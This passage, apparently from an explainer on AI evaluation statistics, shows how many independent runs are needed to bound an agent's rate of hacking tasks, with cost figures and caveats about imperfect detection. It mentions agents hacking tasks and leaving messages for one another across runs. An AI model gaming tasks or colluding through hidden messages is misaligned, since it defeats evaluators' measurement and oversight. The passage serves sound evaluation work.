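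(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no hacks in 300 runs, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't hack in any of its 88 runs under the prompt that named the admin folder, so its true rate could be as high as 3.4%.

A bound of 0.1% would take 3,000 runs. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs, so 3,000 similar runs would cost roughly $3,400. A single run in Thaman's experiment could cost $5 to $50, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost $15,000 to $150,000.

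The evaluators use 300 different tasks because the runs need to be independent. If they ran 100 tasks three times each, and the model always behaved the same way on a given task, they would have only 100 independent observations and a bound of 3%. Runs also aren't independent if agents can leave messages for one another, so each run needs a fresh sandbox with no shared storage.

The bound also applies only to hacks that the evaluators can detect. If their methods catch 80% of hacks and they find none in 300 runs, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.25%, not 1%.
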